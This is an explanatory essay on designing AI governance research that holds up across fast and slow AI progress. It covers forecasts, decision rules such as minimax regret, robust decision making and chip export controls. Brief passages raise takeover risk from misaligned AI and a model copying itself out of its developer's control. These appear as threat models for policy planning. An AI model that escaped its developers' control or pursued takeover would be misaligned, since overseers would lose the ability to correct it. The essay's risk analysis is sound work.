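# Designing AI governance research that stays useful whether AI progress is fast or slow

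## Timelines, takeoff speeds and what governance research is for

Researchers in AI governance study how governments, companies and international bodies should direct the development and use of artificial intelligence. The field is young. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field he was trying to found. Ord writes that the field now has hundreds of practitioners, who are in strong demand from many governments.

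AI governance researchers want to prepare society for *transformative AI*, meaning AI capable enough to change society on the scale of an industrial revolution. They don't know when it will arrive or how quickly it will improve once it can do AI research. A programme that needs eight years to produce results is wasted if transformative AI arrives in two, and a plan built around the companies and officials of 2026 may be worthless if it arrives in 2040.

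### What the research produces

Much of the output of governance research is policy design, meaning rules detailed enough for a legislature or agency to adopt. An older example is the set of trading curbs, including circuit breakers, introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite this case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a "normal technology". For AI itself, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power.

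Legal analysts ask how law should treat unprecedented situations. MacAskill and Moorhouse want work to begin early on two of these, property claims in space and the rights of digital beings. Other researchers propose new institutions or reforms to existing ones, such as removing bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI in government.

Researchers also develop ways to measure what policymakers need to know. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gives the reason for such work: outside observers and policymakers find it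 hard to judge the pace of research because most of it happens inside the companies. Companies also use the results. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on how much AI accelerates progress, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed it.

### Timeline, takeoff and adoption

A *timeline* is how long it will be until AI reaches some stated threshold. The number means nothing without the threshold, and authors choose very different ones. Ord's threshold for transformative AI is a system that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is the more common label but is less clearly defined. Ord mentions a February piece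 in *Nature* arguing that existing systems already qualify.

*Takeoff* is the period between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. "Far beyond" is hard to define, so Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suggests measuring takeoff by its effect on physical technology. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself within months until it can produce centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the same transformation takes some years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, and think AI will either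 speed up research modestly or only keep it from stagnating.

The fast view rests on the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI doing AI research causes AI progress to accelerate rapidly. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the effort AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because developers keep adding chips and each model becomes cheaper to run. At these rates, the change could be abrupt. Two years before AI effort equals human effort, AI's contribution is negligible and total effort is growing by less than a tenth a year. Total effort then doubles in the year before the two are equal and grows thirteenfold in the year after. Progress won't necessarily keep pace with effort, because drug trials and physics experiments take time however many researchers there are, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the gains to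 come unevenly.

The *speed of adoption* is how quickly people and organisations put AI to use. Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often lump together as "AI progress": invention (new methods), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process through which use spreads). Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, workflows and hiring around it. They see something similar in generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

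These three speeds can vary separately. Someone can expect AGI in two years and still expect the economy to look much the same in fifteen years. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe hold roughly this combination. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. Conversely, someone could accept that later date and expect AI to surpass human researchers within months of it.

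Timelines and takeoff speeds are not fully independent, though. Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also have longer timelines to its starting point. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and supply, likely well within a decade. If AI has not reached human parity by then, the growth rates that make a late jump look sudden may no longer hold, which is a further reason to doubt that scenario.

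### Three scenarios

Most of the disagreement that matters for choosing research projects fits into three scenarios, each a combination of timeline, takeoff and adoption.

In the *early explosion*, AI takes over AI research within a year or two. The gains come from better software running on chips that mostly exist already, and AI far surpasses human ability within about a year. The best-known version is AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes its takeoff as running from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Adoption plays little part. The decisive events happen inside a few companies, and according to Cotra, physical technology barely improves during them, so a government watching factories and employment figures would see little until late.

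In *steady progress*, AI keeps improving for ten years or more without a sudden jump, and becomes transformative around 2035 to 2040. AI helps with AI research, but the feedback loop also needs robots, chip plants and power stations, which take time to build. Ord writes that by 2035 the US will be in the presidential term after next, a burst bubble may have removed today's leading AI companies, and China may have used the 13 years since the first export controls to build a strong domestic chip industry. Institutions have time to learn from mistakes, but much of what people wrote for the world of 2026 no longer applies.

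In *slow spread*, capable AI may arrive early or late, but the economy takes decades to absorb it. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's median expectation. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in practice, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Such errors, and the regulation that follows, keep adoption slow where the stakes are high. Governance in this scenario mostly deals with accidents, misuse and inequality, sector by sector.

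The three scenarios leave out some possibilities, such as a sudden jump in AI progress in 2045 or a slowdown that governments or companies agree on. They are test cases for a plan, and a plan that does well in all three could still fail in another.

### How far forecasters disagree

The most striking recent forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with the best records on geopolitical questions. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, sets the panel's answer beside that of investor Nathan Benaich, whose annual *State of AI Report* ends with predictions for the next twelve months. Metaculus is a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, and its figures below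 come from its list of AGI questions.

| Forecaster and date | What is to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| The same | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
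| *State of AI Report*, 8 October 2026 (Lee) | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord, 2026 (Forethought) | Transformative AI, by his bar above | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, surveyed April–May 2026, published 2 June (Lee) | AGI: better than top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

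A good deal of the 23-year gap in the last column comes from people answering different questions, though some of it is real disagreement.

The thresholds differ. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to do AI research, while the Institute's panel considered AI that could do nearly all non-physical work within a cost limit. The two Metaculus forecasts from the same month differ by four years because of their definitions alone. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize a third Metaculus question, on "human-machine intelligence parity", which is defined by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the result is little guide to AI's effects on the world. News reports often omit the definition. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), for example, gave the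 Metaculus median as 2033 without specifying the question.

The two forecasts also rest on different conditions, both of which make their dates earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. The AI Futures forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about whether its numbers described what will happen or what would happen if everyone went as fast as technically possible, and it decided that they describe the second. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report gives a median of 2050 on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, which its panel considered about 80% likely. The panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of that, or about 40%.

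A single year also doesn't show how widely a forecast spreads its probability. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of AI 2027, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran past 2050. Ord concludes that planners should act on the whole distribution rather than pick one year.

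Forecasts also depend on when they are made. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines that milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In that August update, Brendan Halstead gave a 20% chance that the Automated Coder would not exist by January 2035. Less than three months later, he and his co-authors all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a higher bar, in 2027. The Institute's panel answered in the spring, before any of the evidence that caused this shift appeared.

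The biggest single influence on the November forecast was METR's report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and attributed most of the speedup to AI. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate. Lifland and colleagues published the forecast in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google that show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks and forecasts imply. He finds that the gap is widening.

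Track records favour the faster forecasts, at least on capability. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. But Todd and most other forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. The record is therefore a reason to take the early explosion more seriously than the Institute's 2050 implies, but it gives little reason to expect fast adoption.

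### Two projects

Suppose a small research team is choosing its next project in January 2027. It could draft a pause agreement, ready for today's leading AI companies to sign, that specifies which measurement triggers the pause, what work stops and who checks compliance. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause of this kind. The team could finish the draft in four months, in time for the summer deadline it would face if the Superhuman AI Researcher is due that autumn. If transformative AI comes in 2038 instead, some of those companies may no longer exist, and the trigger will refer to measurements that nobody uses any more.

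The other candidate is a doctoral programme in AI law that admits its first students in autumn 2027. They graduate in the early 2030s, and by about 2037 the best of them hold senior posts in ministries and regulators. Under steady progress, they would write and enforce the rules. In an early explosion, they would still be early in their doctorates when companies and governments made the most important decisions.

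## Robust work, no-regret measures, hedges and conditional bets

The draft pause agreement and the doctoral programme in AI law are both *conditional bets*, meaning work that is very useful if its premise holds and of little use if it doesn't. Their premises are opposites, so a research director who doesn't know which is true may want another kind of work. People in the field have several names for the alternatives and often use them loosely.

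*Robust work* keeps an acceptable value in every scenario considered, so the term requires a list of scenarios and a threshold for acceptable value. A *no-regret measure* is worth the resources it uses in every listed scenario. This test is stricter because work can have acceptable value in every scenario and still use more resources than it is worth. A *hedge* is work that an organisation adds to its other projects because it is useful in scenarios where they fail. Whether a project is a hedge therefore depends on what else the organisation does. The doctoral programme is a hedge for a group whose other staff all write emergency plans, but at a law faculty that already trains regulators, it would only add to work that depends on the same scenarios.

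"Robust" has competing definitions. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. In the RAND report *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. A project that achieves almost nothing in one scenario can pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it does no harm there, but it fails RAND's test if another project would have achieved a lot.

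### An imaginary choice between three projects

The following example and its numbers are made up. A team can choose one of three projects, and each project's value depends only on whether takeoff is fast or slow.

| Project | Fast | Slow | Expected value at even odds | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: emergency plans for an intelligence explosion | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 7 |
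| B: institutions for slow adoption | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| C: reporting and government expertise | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last three columns correspond to three rules for choosing, and they don't agree.

*Expected value* is the average payoff, weighted by probability. At even odds A has the highest expected value, but the ranking depends on the odds. If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, A is worth 1 + 9*p*, B is worth 8 − 8*p*, and C is always worth 5. C has the highest expected value when *p* is between 0.375 and 0.444, though its lead is never more than 0.3 points. B is the best choice below that range, and A is the best choice above it.

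*Maximin*, a rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, requires no probabilities. The planner chooses the project whose worst payoff is highest, which is C. The drawback is that only the worst case counts. If A were worth 1,000 in a fast takeoff instead of 10, the planner would still choose C.

Another statistician, L. J. Savage, proposed *minimax regret*. Regret is the gap between what a project achieves in a scenario and what the best available project would have achieved there. In a fast takeoff the best payoff is 10, so the regrets are 0 for A, 10 for B and 5 for C. In a slow takeoff the best payoff is 8, so the regrets are 7, 0 and 3. The planner chooses the project whose largest regret is smallest, which is again C. Unlike maximin, this rule responds to large upsides. If A were worth 1,000 in a fast takeoff, the regret from choosing C would be 995, and the planner would switch to A.

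Lempert and colleagues use Savage's measure of regret but warn against following his rule mechanically. The rule can give too much weight to improbable disasters. When a group uses it, a fear held by one person counts as much as one held by fifty, and members can change the result by misreporting the weight they give to each future.

Another weakness of the rule, well known in decision theory, is that adding a project can change the planner's choice even when she doesn't choose the new project. For example, a fourth project worth 14 in a fast takeoff and 0 in a slow one would raise the best payoff in a fast takeoff to 14. C's largest regret would rise to 9, while A's would stay at 7 and the fourth project's would be 8, so the planner would switch from C to A. A research team that uses minimax regret should therefore be careful about which projects it puts on the list.

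### Hard cases

Suppose the team calls any value of 4 or more acceptable, and each project costs the equivalent of 2 points. C is then both robust and a no-regret measure, while A and B are conditional bets that would each waste money in one scenario. If C cost 6 points instead, it would still be robust, because it delivers 5 points whatever happens, but it would no longer be a no-regret measure, because it would cost more than it delivers. Costs can also fall on people outside the team. A reporting rule may cost a ministry very little and thousands of companies a great deal, and it is a no-regret measure only if its benefits exceed the combined cost.

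Narayanan and Kapoor use "no regret" for three large groups of policies, which include early-warning systems, whistleblower protections, AI literacy, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. They argue that these policies will help however AI develops. That may well be right, but a policy can help in every scenario and still cost more than the help is worth. It would be safer to call these policies candidates for robust work until someone has estimated their costs.

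The term "no-regret" is also easy to confuse with Savage's regret. At a cost of 2 points, C is a no-regret measure, yet it has a Savage regret of 5 in a fast takeoff. The no-regret test compares C with doing nothing, while Savage's regret compares it with the best thing the team could have done. Officials who adopt a no-regret measure may still wish they had spent their time on something else.

B shows that a hedge can be a poor project on its own, since it comes last in each of the final three columns. But suppose a team has put all its effort into A, and that half the effort earns half the payoff (diminishing returns would change the numbers). Moving half its effort to B gives the team 5 points in a fast takeoff and 4.5 in a slow one. The worst case rises from 1 to 4.5, while the expected value at even odds falls by 0.75 points. House insurance is similar, in that buying it is sensible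 even though most buyers lose money on it.

Two bets together can do better than robust work. If the team puts 59% of its effort into A and 41% into B, it gets 5.9 points in a fast takeoff and 3.9 in a slow one. Its largest regret is 4.1, compared with 5 for C. So an organisation big enough to run several projects may get robust results without each project being robust.

A bet can also produce something useful when its premise fails. If the pause agreement turns out to be premature, its clauses on who may inspect a data centre might still be usable years later, and its drafters will have learned what companies will and won't accept. In the table, this raises A's payoff in a slow takeoff. An increase from 1 to 3 would give A the same largest regret as C. A would still be a bet, since 3 is below the acceptable level and far below 10, but it would be a much better one. Teams working on emergency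 plans could probably gain some of this benefit with little extra effort by deciding early which parts should outlast the emergency.

The worst bets do damage when their premise fails. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a fourth group of policies that they expect to help if AI is a normal technology: promoting competition, including through open model releases, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one. They accept that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously for now and preparing to change course if AI's trajectory changes. That is reasonable if AI spreads slowly, because governments would have years to react. In an early explosion they might have months, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Such a policy needs a negative number in the "fast" column, because a 0 would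 understate the risk.

### Robust decision making

A table with two scenarios leaves out most of what a planner doesn't know. Lempert and colleagues developed *robust decision making* for *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties to a decision don't know or can't agree on how events unfold, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. RAND's analysts start with a plan and use a computer to look for futures in which it fails, whereas the usual approach is to agree on a forecast and then find the plan that suits it best.

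They first list the uncertainties outside the planner's control (X), the policy levers (L), the relationships that connect actions to results (R) and the measures of success (M), together abbreviated to XLRM. For the imaginary team, X would include takeoff speed and how many officials leave for industry. L would be the three projects, and R would include how long a ministry takes to act on a report. M might be how many months of warning the government gains.

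The analysts then build a model that can generate hundreds to millions of futures by varying the uncertain quantities, and sometimes the relationships too. They run each plan through these futures and calculate its regret:

regret of plan *j* in future *f* = best performance of any plan in *f* − performance of *j* in *f*

They sometimes divide the result by the best performance, because falling $100 short matters more when the best plan earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. They also repeat the calculation for different measures of success, since one party may care about economic growth and another about the environment.

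Next, the computer searches for futures in which a promising plan has high regret, and the analysts work out what those futures have in common. They revise the plan to address the weakness and test it again. The improved plan is usually adaptive, with a first step and rules for changing course as information arrives, which makes warning signals valuable. The analysis ends with a plan and a description of the futures in which it still does badly, so whoever adopts the plan knows which futures they are treating as unimportant.

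A crude version of the search shows where project C is vulnerable. Its payoff of 5 in a fast takeoff assumes that officials can act on the reports in time. If that payoff falls below 3, the largest regret from C exceeds 7, and A becomes the better choice under Savage's rule. C is therefore at risk in futures where companies file their reports but the government takes six months to read them. The obvious fix is to add part of A to C by deciding in advance who may act on an alarming report and what they may do.

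Lempert and colleagues applied the method to global sustainable development, with RAND experts standing in for the opposing sides. They tested three fixed strategies, named Stay the Course, Slight Speed-Up and Crash Effort, against many combinations of economic growth and the rate at which growth becomes less polluting, and found that none was robust. They then turned to strategies built around environmental milestones and settled on a contingent version called Safety Valve. They searched for the futures in which Safety Valve did worst, and only then used probabilities to compare it with the best alternative. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still recommends the method for climate policy, as a way to make better decisions without better predictions.

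Nobody appears to have published a full application of robust decision making to AI governance, with a simulation and a systematic search for failures. The closest work is Mengesha (2026), *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which recommends the method because plans that rest on a forecast tend to fail. Either the parties never agree on the forecast, or they agree and it is wrong. AI companies' safety policies contain triggers for stronger safeguards, but according to Mengesha the triggers are internal to each company and specific to one type of hazard, which leaves gaps, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself.

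Mengesha's remedy is a public registry. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicting plans. The proposal borrows the idea of testing plans against many scenarios, but Mengesha ran no simulations and did not calculate regret, so it provides no evidence about which policies are robust. A registry could still provide a record of how the main actors intend to behave, which a simulation of AI governance would need and currently lacks.

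### Can planners do without probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the expected-value column. In their view, a probability has a sound basis if it comes from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. Estimates of AI risk have neither, and forecasters' numbers often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are no easier to estimate, because experts disagree even about whether some policies would increase or reduce the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

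The political argument has much less force for a research team than for a legislature. A team that chooses to write emergency plans restricts nobody, even if its estimate of *p* is little more than a hunch. The argument regains its force if the team then uses the same hunch to justify recommending licences or bans.

The argument about evidence does apply to research planning, because there is no record of past intelligence explosions from which to estimate *p*. But the same argument also weakens the rules that use no probabilities. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that officials deciding how to use AI in public services often don't know which outcomes are possible, what their options are or where the problem begins and ends. She attributes this partly to the vague definition of AI and partly to systems that behave in ways their designers didn't foresee, and she doesn't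 expect time or new information to resolve it. She advises officials to pay attention to how they frame a decision and when they make it. If she is right, a planner can't confidently fill in the table that both maximin and minimax regret need.

A more direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that planners who refuse to state probabilities end up using them anyway. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) challenge RAND's approach by raising the possibility that choosing the robust option seems sensible only because people quietly rely on the kind of probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

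The choice of scenarios is the clearest case. An analyst can't include every imaginable future, because every plan fails in some of them. Lempert and colleagues therefore include only plausible futures, meaning those that current information can't refute. They advise including doubtful ones, since leaving out an important future is the worse mistake. But one of their examples of useful information is that economic growth is unlikely to average more than 4% a year over the twenty-first century. That is a judgement of probability, and it would exclude most versions of the early explosion before the analysis began. The "fast" column would then disappear, and B would win under every rule.

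Treating all scenarios as equally likely doesn't avoid the problem, because the best option then depends on how the planner divides up the future, even if her other views stay the same. With one fast scenario and one slow one, equal weights favour A. With the previous section's three scenarios, two of which are slow (steady progress and slow spread), equal weights give a fast takeoff a probability of one third, and B scores highest, with 5.3 points to C's 5 and A's 4.

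The payoffs also depend on probability estimates. Emergency plans are valuable in a fast takeoff only if a government or company uses them, so their payoff of 10 already includes a guess about how likely that is.

So planners have to judge likelihoods, but they don't need a precise number. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how far the probabilities would have to move before the conclusion changed. In the example, choosing between A and C only requires deciding whether the probability of a fast takeoff is above or below 44%. A planner who can't decide that can start from a range of probabilities. The table below shows the most that each project's expected value could fall below the best project's at any probability in the range.

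| Probability of a fast takeoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–50% | 5.3 | **1.5** | 2.2 |
| 20–60% | 3.6 | 3.2 | **1.4** |
| 35–65% | **1.1** | 4.1 | 1.9 |

C is the safest choice only in the middle row. The bottom row uses the range that Lifland and colleagues gave for AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Someone who treats that as a proxy for a fast takeoff should write emergency plans, whichever figure in the range they accept. These ranges are still subjective, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out, and a planner who draws one too narrowly will be overconfident. But a planner who applies maximin or minimax regret to the original table ignores even this rough information, which would change her choice in two of the three rows.

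The definition of "good enough" needs the same scrutiny. Mogensen and Thorstad also question whether planners have good reason to settle for an acceptable result when they could look for the best one and still take robustness into account. Suppose the team accepts any project within 2 points of the best expected value. C passes if the probability of a fast takeoff is between 13% and 67%, while A passes over a wider range, at anything above 29%. If the team accepts a shortfall of 4 points, C has the wider range, passing at anything up to 89%, while A passes only above 18%. A team that calls its work robust should therefore state the shortfall it accepted, and should choose that figure before it sees which project benefits.

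## What it costs to plan for the wrong scenario

In the hypothetical choice between three projects, preparing for the wrong takeoff speed was about equally bad either way. If being unprepared for a fast takeoff is far worse than the opposite mistake, researchers should prepare for one even if they think it unlikely. They should be more hesitant if that preparation would do serious damage should takeoff turn out to be slow.

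### What researchers lose

A researcher who prepares for a fast takeoff gives up slower projects, and if the takeoff doesn't come, she has lost what those projects would have achieved. In his Forethought essay, Ord says he hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about the gravest risks facing humanity, because he thought AGI might be too close. It came out in time, and he often meets people who work on those risks because they read it. He then thought it was too late to write another book, and now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

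Naming a date can also damage researchers' credibility. Ord observes that academics may give a year as their median estimate, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because many news outlets reported AI 2027, which was meant as an illustration, as a firm prediction. The embarrassment would also affect colleagues who never named a year. If transformative AI came in 2035, people working on catastrophic risk might have lost much of their influence by the time they needed it.

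A researcher who wrongly bets on slow progress risks less damage to her reputation. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 while she is halfway through a doctoral programme, her plans will look no more foolish than those of most ministries and universities. Cautious people therefore have a reason to avoid emergency planning, whatever its value to the world. Within the field, researchers may instead feel pressure to plan for fast progress. Ord sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, and he worries that the field may have moved from hedging against early AI to betting on it, though he isn't sure.

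Most of these losses are reversible, since people can change projects and, more slowly, rebuild a reputation. The losses to everyone else are larger, and some are permanent.

### Is being unprepared the worse mistake?

The argument that it is worse to be unprepared for a fast takeoff has three premises: the harm would be larger, it would be harder to reverse, and society has done less to insure against it.

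*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI may well be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced and that people may get only one chance to handle it. If so, mishandling it would do far more harm than wasting a few research careers.

But this comparison exaggerates the harm from having no plan, because a catastrophe might happen even if researchers had prepared. Only the harm that a plan would have prevented should count. To use made-up numbers, suppose a fast takeoff has a 10% chance, and a good plan would cut the risk of catastrophe in it from 20% to 19%. Having no plan then adds one in a thousand to the overall risk. With billions of lives at stake, that could still outweigh the careers of everyone in the field. But someone who doubts that governments would follow the plan can take the danger seriously and still reject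 the premise that a plan would reduce it.

The premise about reversibility is mostly right. Ord thinks the uncertainty about timelines probably won't clear up until it is too late for anything but knee-jerk responses. Governments that prepared for an intelligence explosion that didn't come would have years to repeal their measures. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar repeal. The US government once put export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Repeal isn't guaranteed, though. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention that FBI surveillance grew after terrorists took up dynamite, and that Americans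 accepted it.

Whether society is underinsured depends on which part of it is planning. The AI Futures Project claims that papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also compares the 400 or more people Microsoft reported working on bias, privacy and fairness with roughly 125 alignment researchers at all companies combined, but it extrapolated the second figure from a 2022 projection.

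These figures mostly concern technical research, and governance may be different. Ord thinks governments, civil society and academics should hedge more against early AI, but that the professionals already working on the AI transition hedge strongly against it. A new emergency-planning project would therefore fill a bigger gap in a finance ministry than in a specialist AI governance group. Society is also not well prepared for the problems of slow progress. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the US federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety research.

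### Can preparing for superintelligence do harm?

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence will make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They mainly criticise nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on publishing model weights.

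They point out that many organisations already know how to build capable models and that training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need ever harsher controls to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If it succeeded, a few companies would dominate the market and many products would depend on the same model. Attackers could then exploit one flaw in all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the access needed to study safety. And if someone leaked the weights anyway, society would have neglected its other defences.

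Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the uncertainty. They think nuclear war is different because more observation probably wouldn't reveal whether one is coming. They want policymakers to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, by funding research on AI risks and monitoring how people use AI and where it fails.

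The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction. Forecasters also disagree about the risk of nuclear war. On Metaculus, the lower- and upper-quartile estimates of the chance of one before 2050 were 16% and 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about harms such as the erosion of social trust, which nobody can model precisely either.

The group's larger complaint is that people who set aside speculative risks treat uncertainty as safety. It compares them to people the economist Tyler Cowen described in early March 2020, who accepted that COVID-19 cases were growing exponentially but thought the worst outcomes unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. The group adds that people should start preparing even if the danger is decades away. Many now wish earlier generations had built more houses and prescribed fewer antibiotics.

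The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor, in criticizing nonproliferation, are attacking a view that almost nobody holds. It wants rules for the big companies and treaties between countries, rather than a ban on open models that leaves those companies alone. It expects these rules and treaties to reduce the concentration of power as well as the risk of misalignment.

The comparison with COVID-19 is only partly fair. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it is inferring the advice to neglect speculative risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly give. They do recommend early-warning systems and incident reports, which a government also needs at the start of a pandemic.

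The main disagreement is about whether the evidence will arrive in time. Astronomers had seven years between the warning about the asteroid YR4 and its possible impact, whereas an early intelligence explosion might leave governments only months. Narayanan and Kapoor don't face this problem because they reject the idea of a fast takeoff, but a researcher who gives one even a 10% chance does.

Timing also affects how useful nonproliferation is. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, because openly available models are only that far behind the best ones. If capabilities spread slowly over decades, a few months hardly matter. In an early explosion, those months could be most of the time available, but they would help only if someone had worked out what to do with them.

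Most of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come from measures that have taken effect, so researchers can write emergency plans without contradicting their argument, as long as the plans specify what evidence would trigger them and when they would expire. A finished plan still carries some risk because it would make unilateral executive action easier. Narayanan and Kapoor note that such action is already tempting because it is easier than ordinary lawmaking.

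### Chip export controls

US controls on chip exports may help if transformative AI comes soon but do damage if it comes later. In October 2022 the US banned the export to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, and it has also restricted exports of the equipment for making such chips. According to Ord, the White House considered the danger that this would push China to build its own chip industry, but was focused on shorter timelines. That industry may not be ready if transformative AI comes in 2028, but if it comes in 2035, the controls may have helped China get ahead.

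*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives evidence that the controls have sped up the growth of China's chip industry. Before the US and its allies tightened the controls, Chinese firms supplied 10–15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China. Their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. For decades, Chinese companies had resisted official pressure to buy local chips because foreign ones were generally better. They had their own reason to switch once Washington threatened to cut off their foreign supply.

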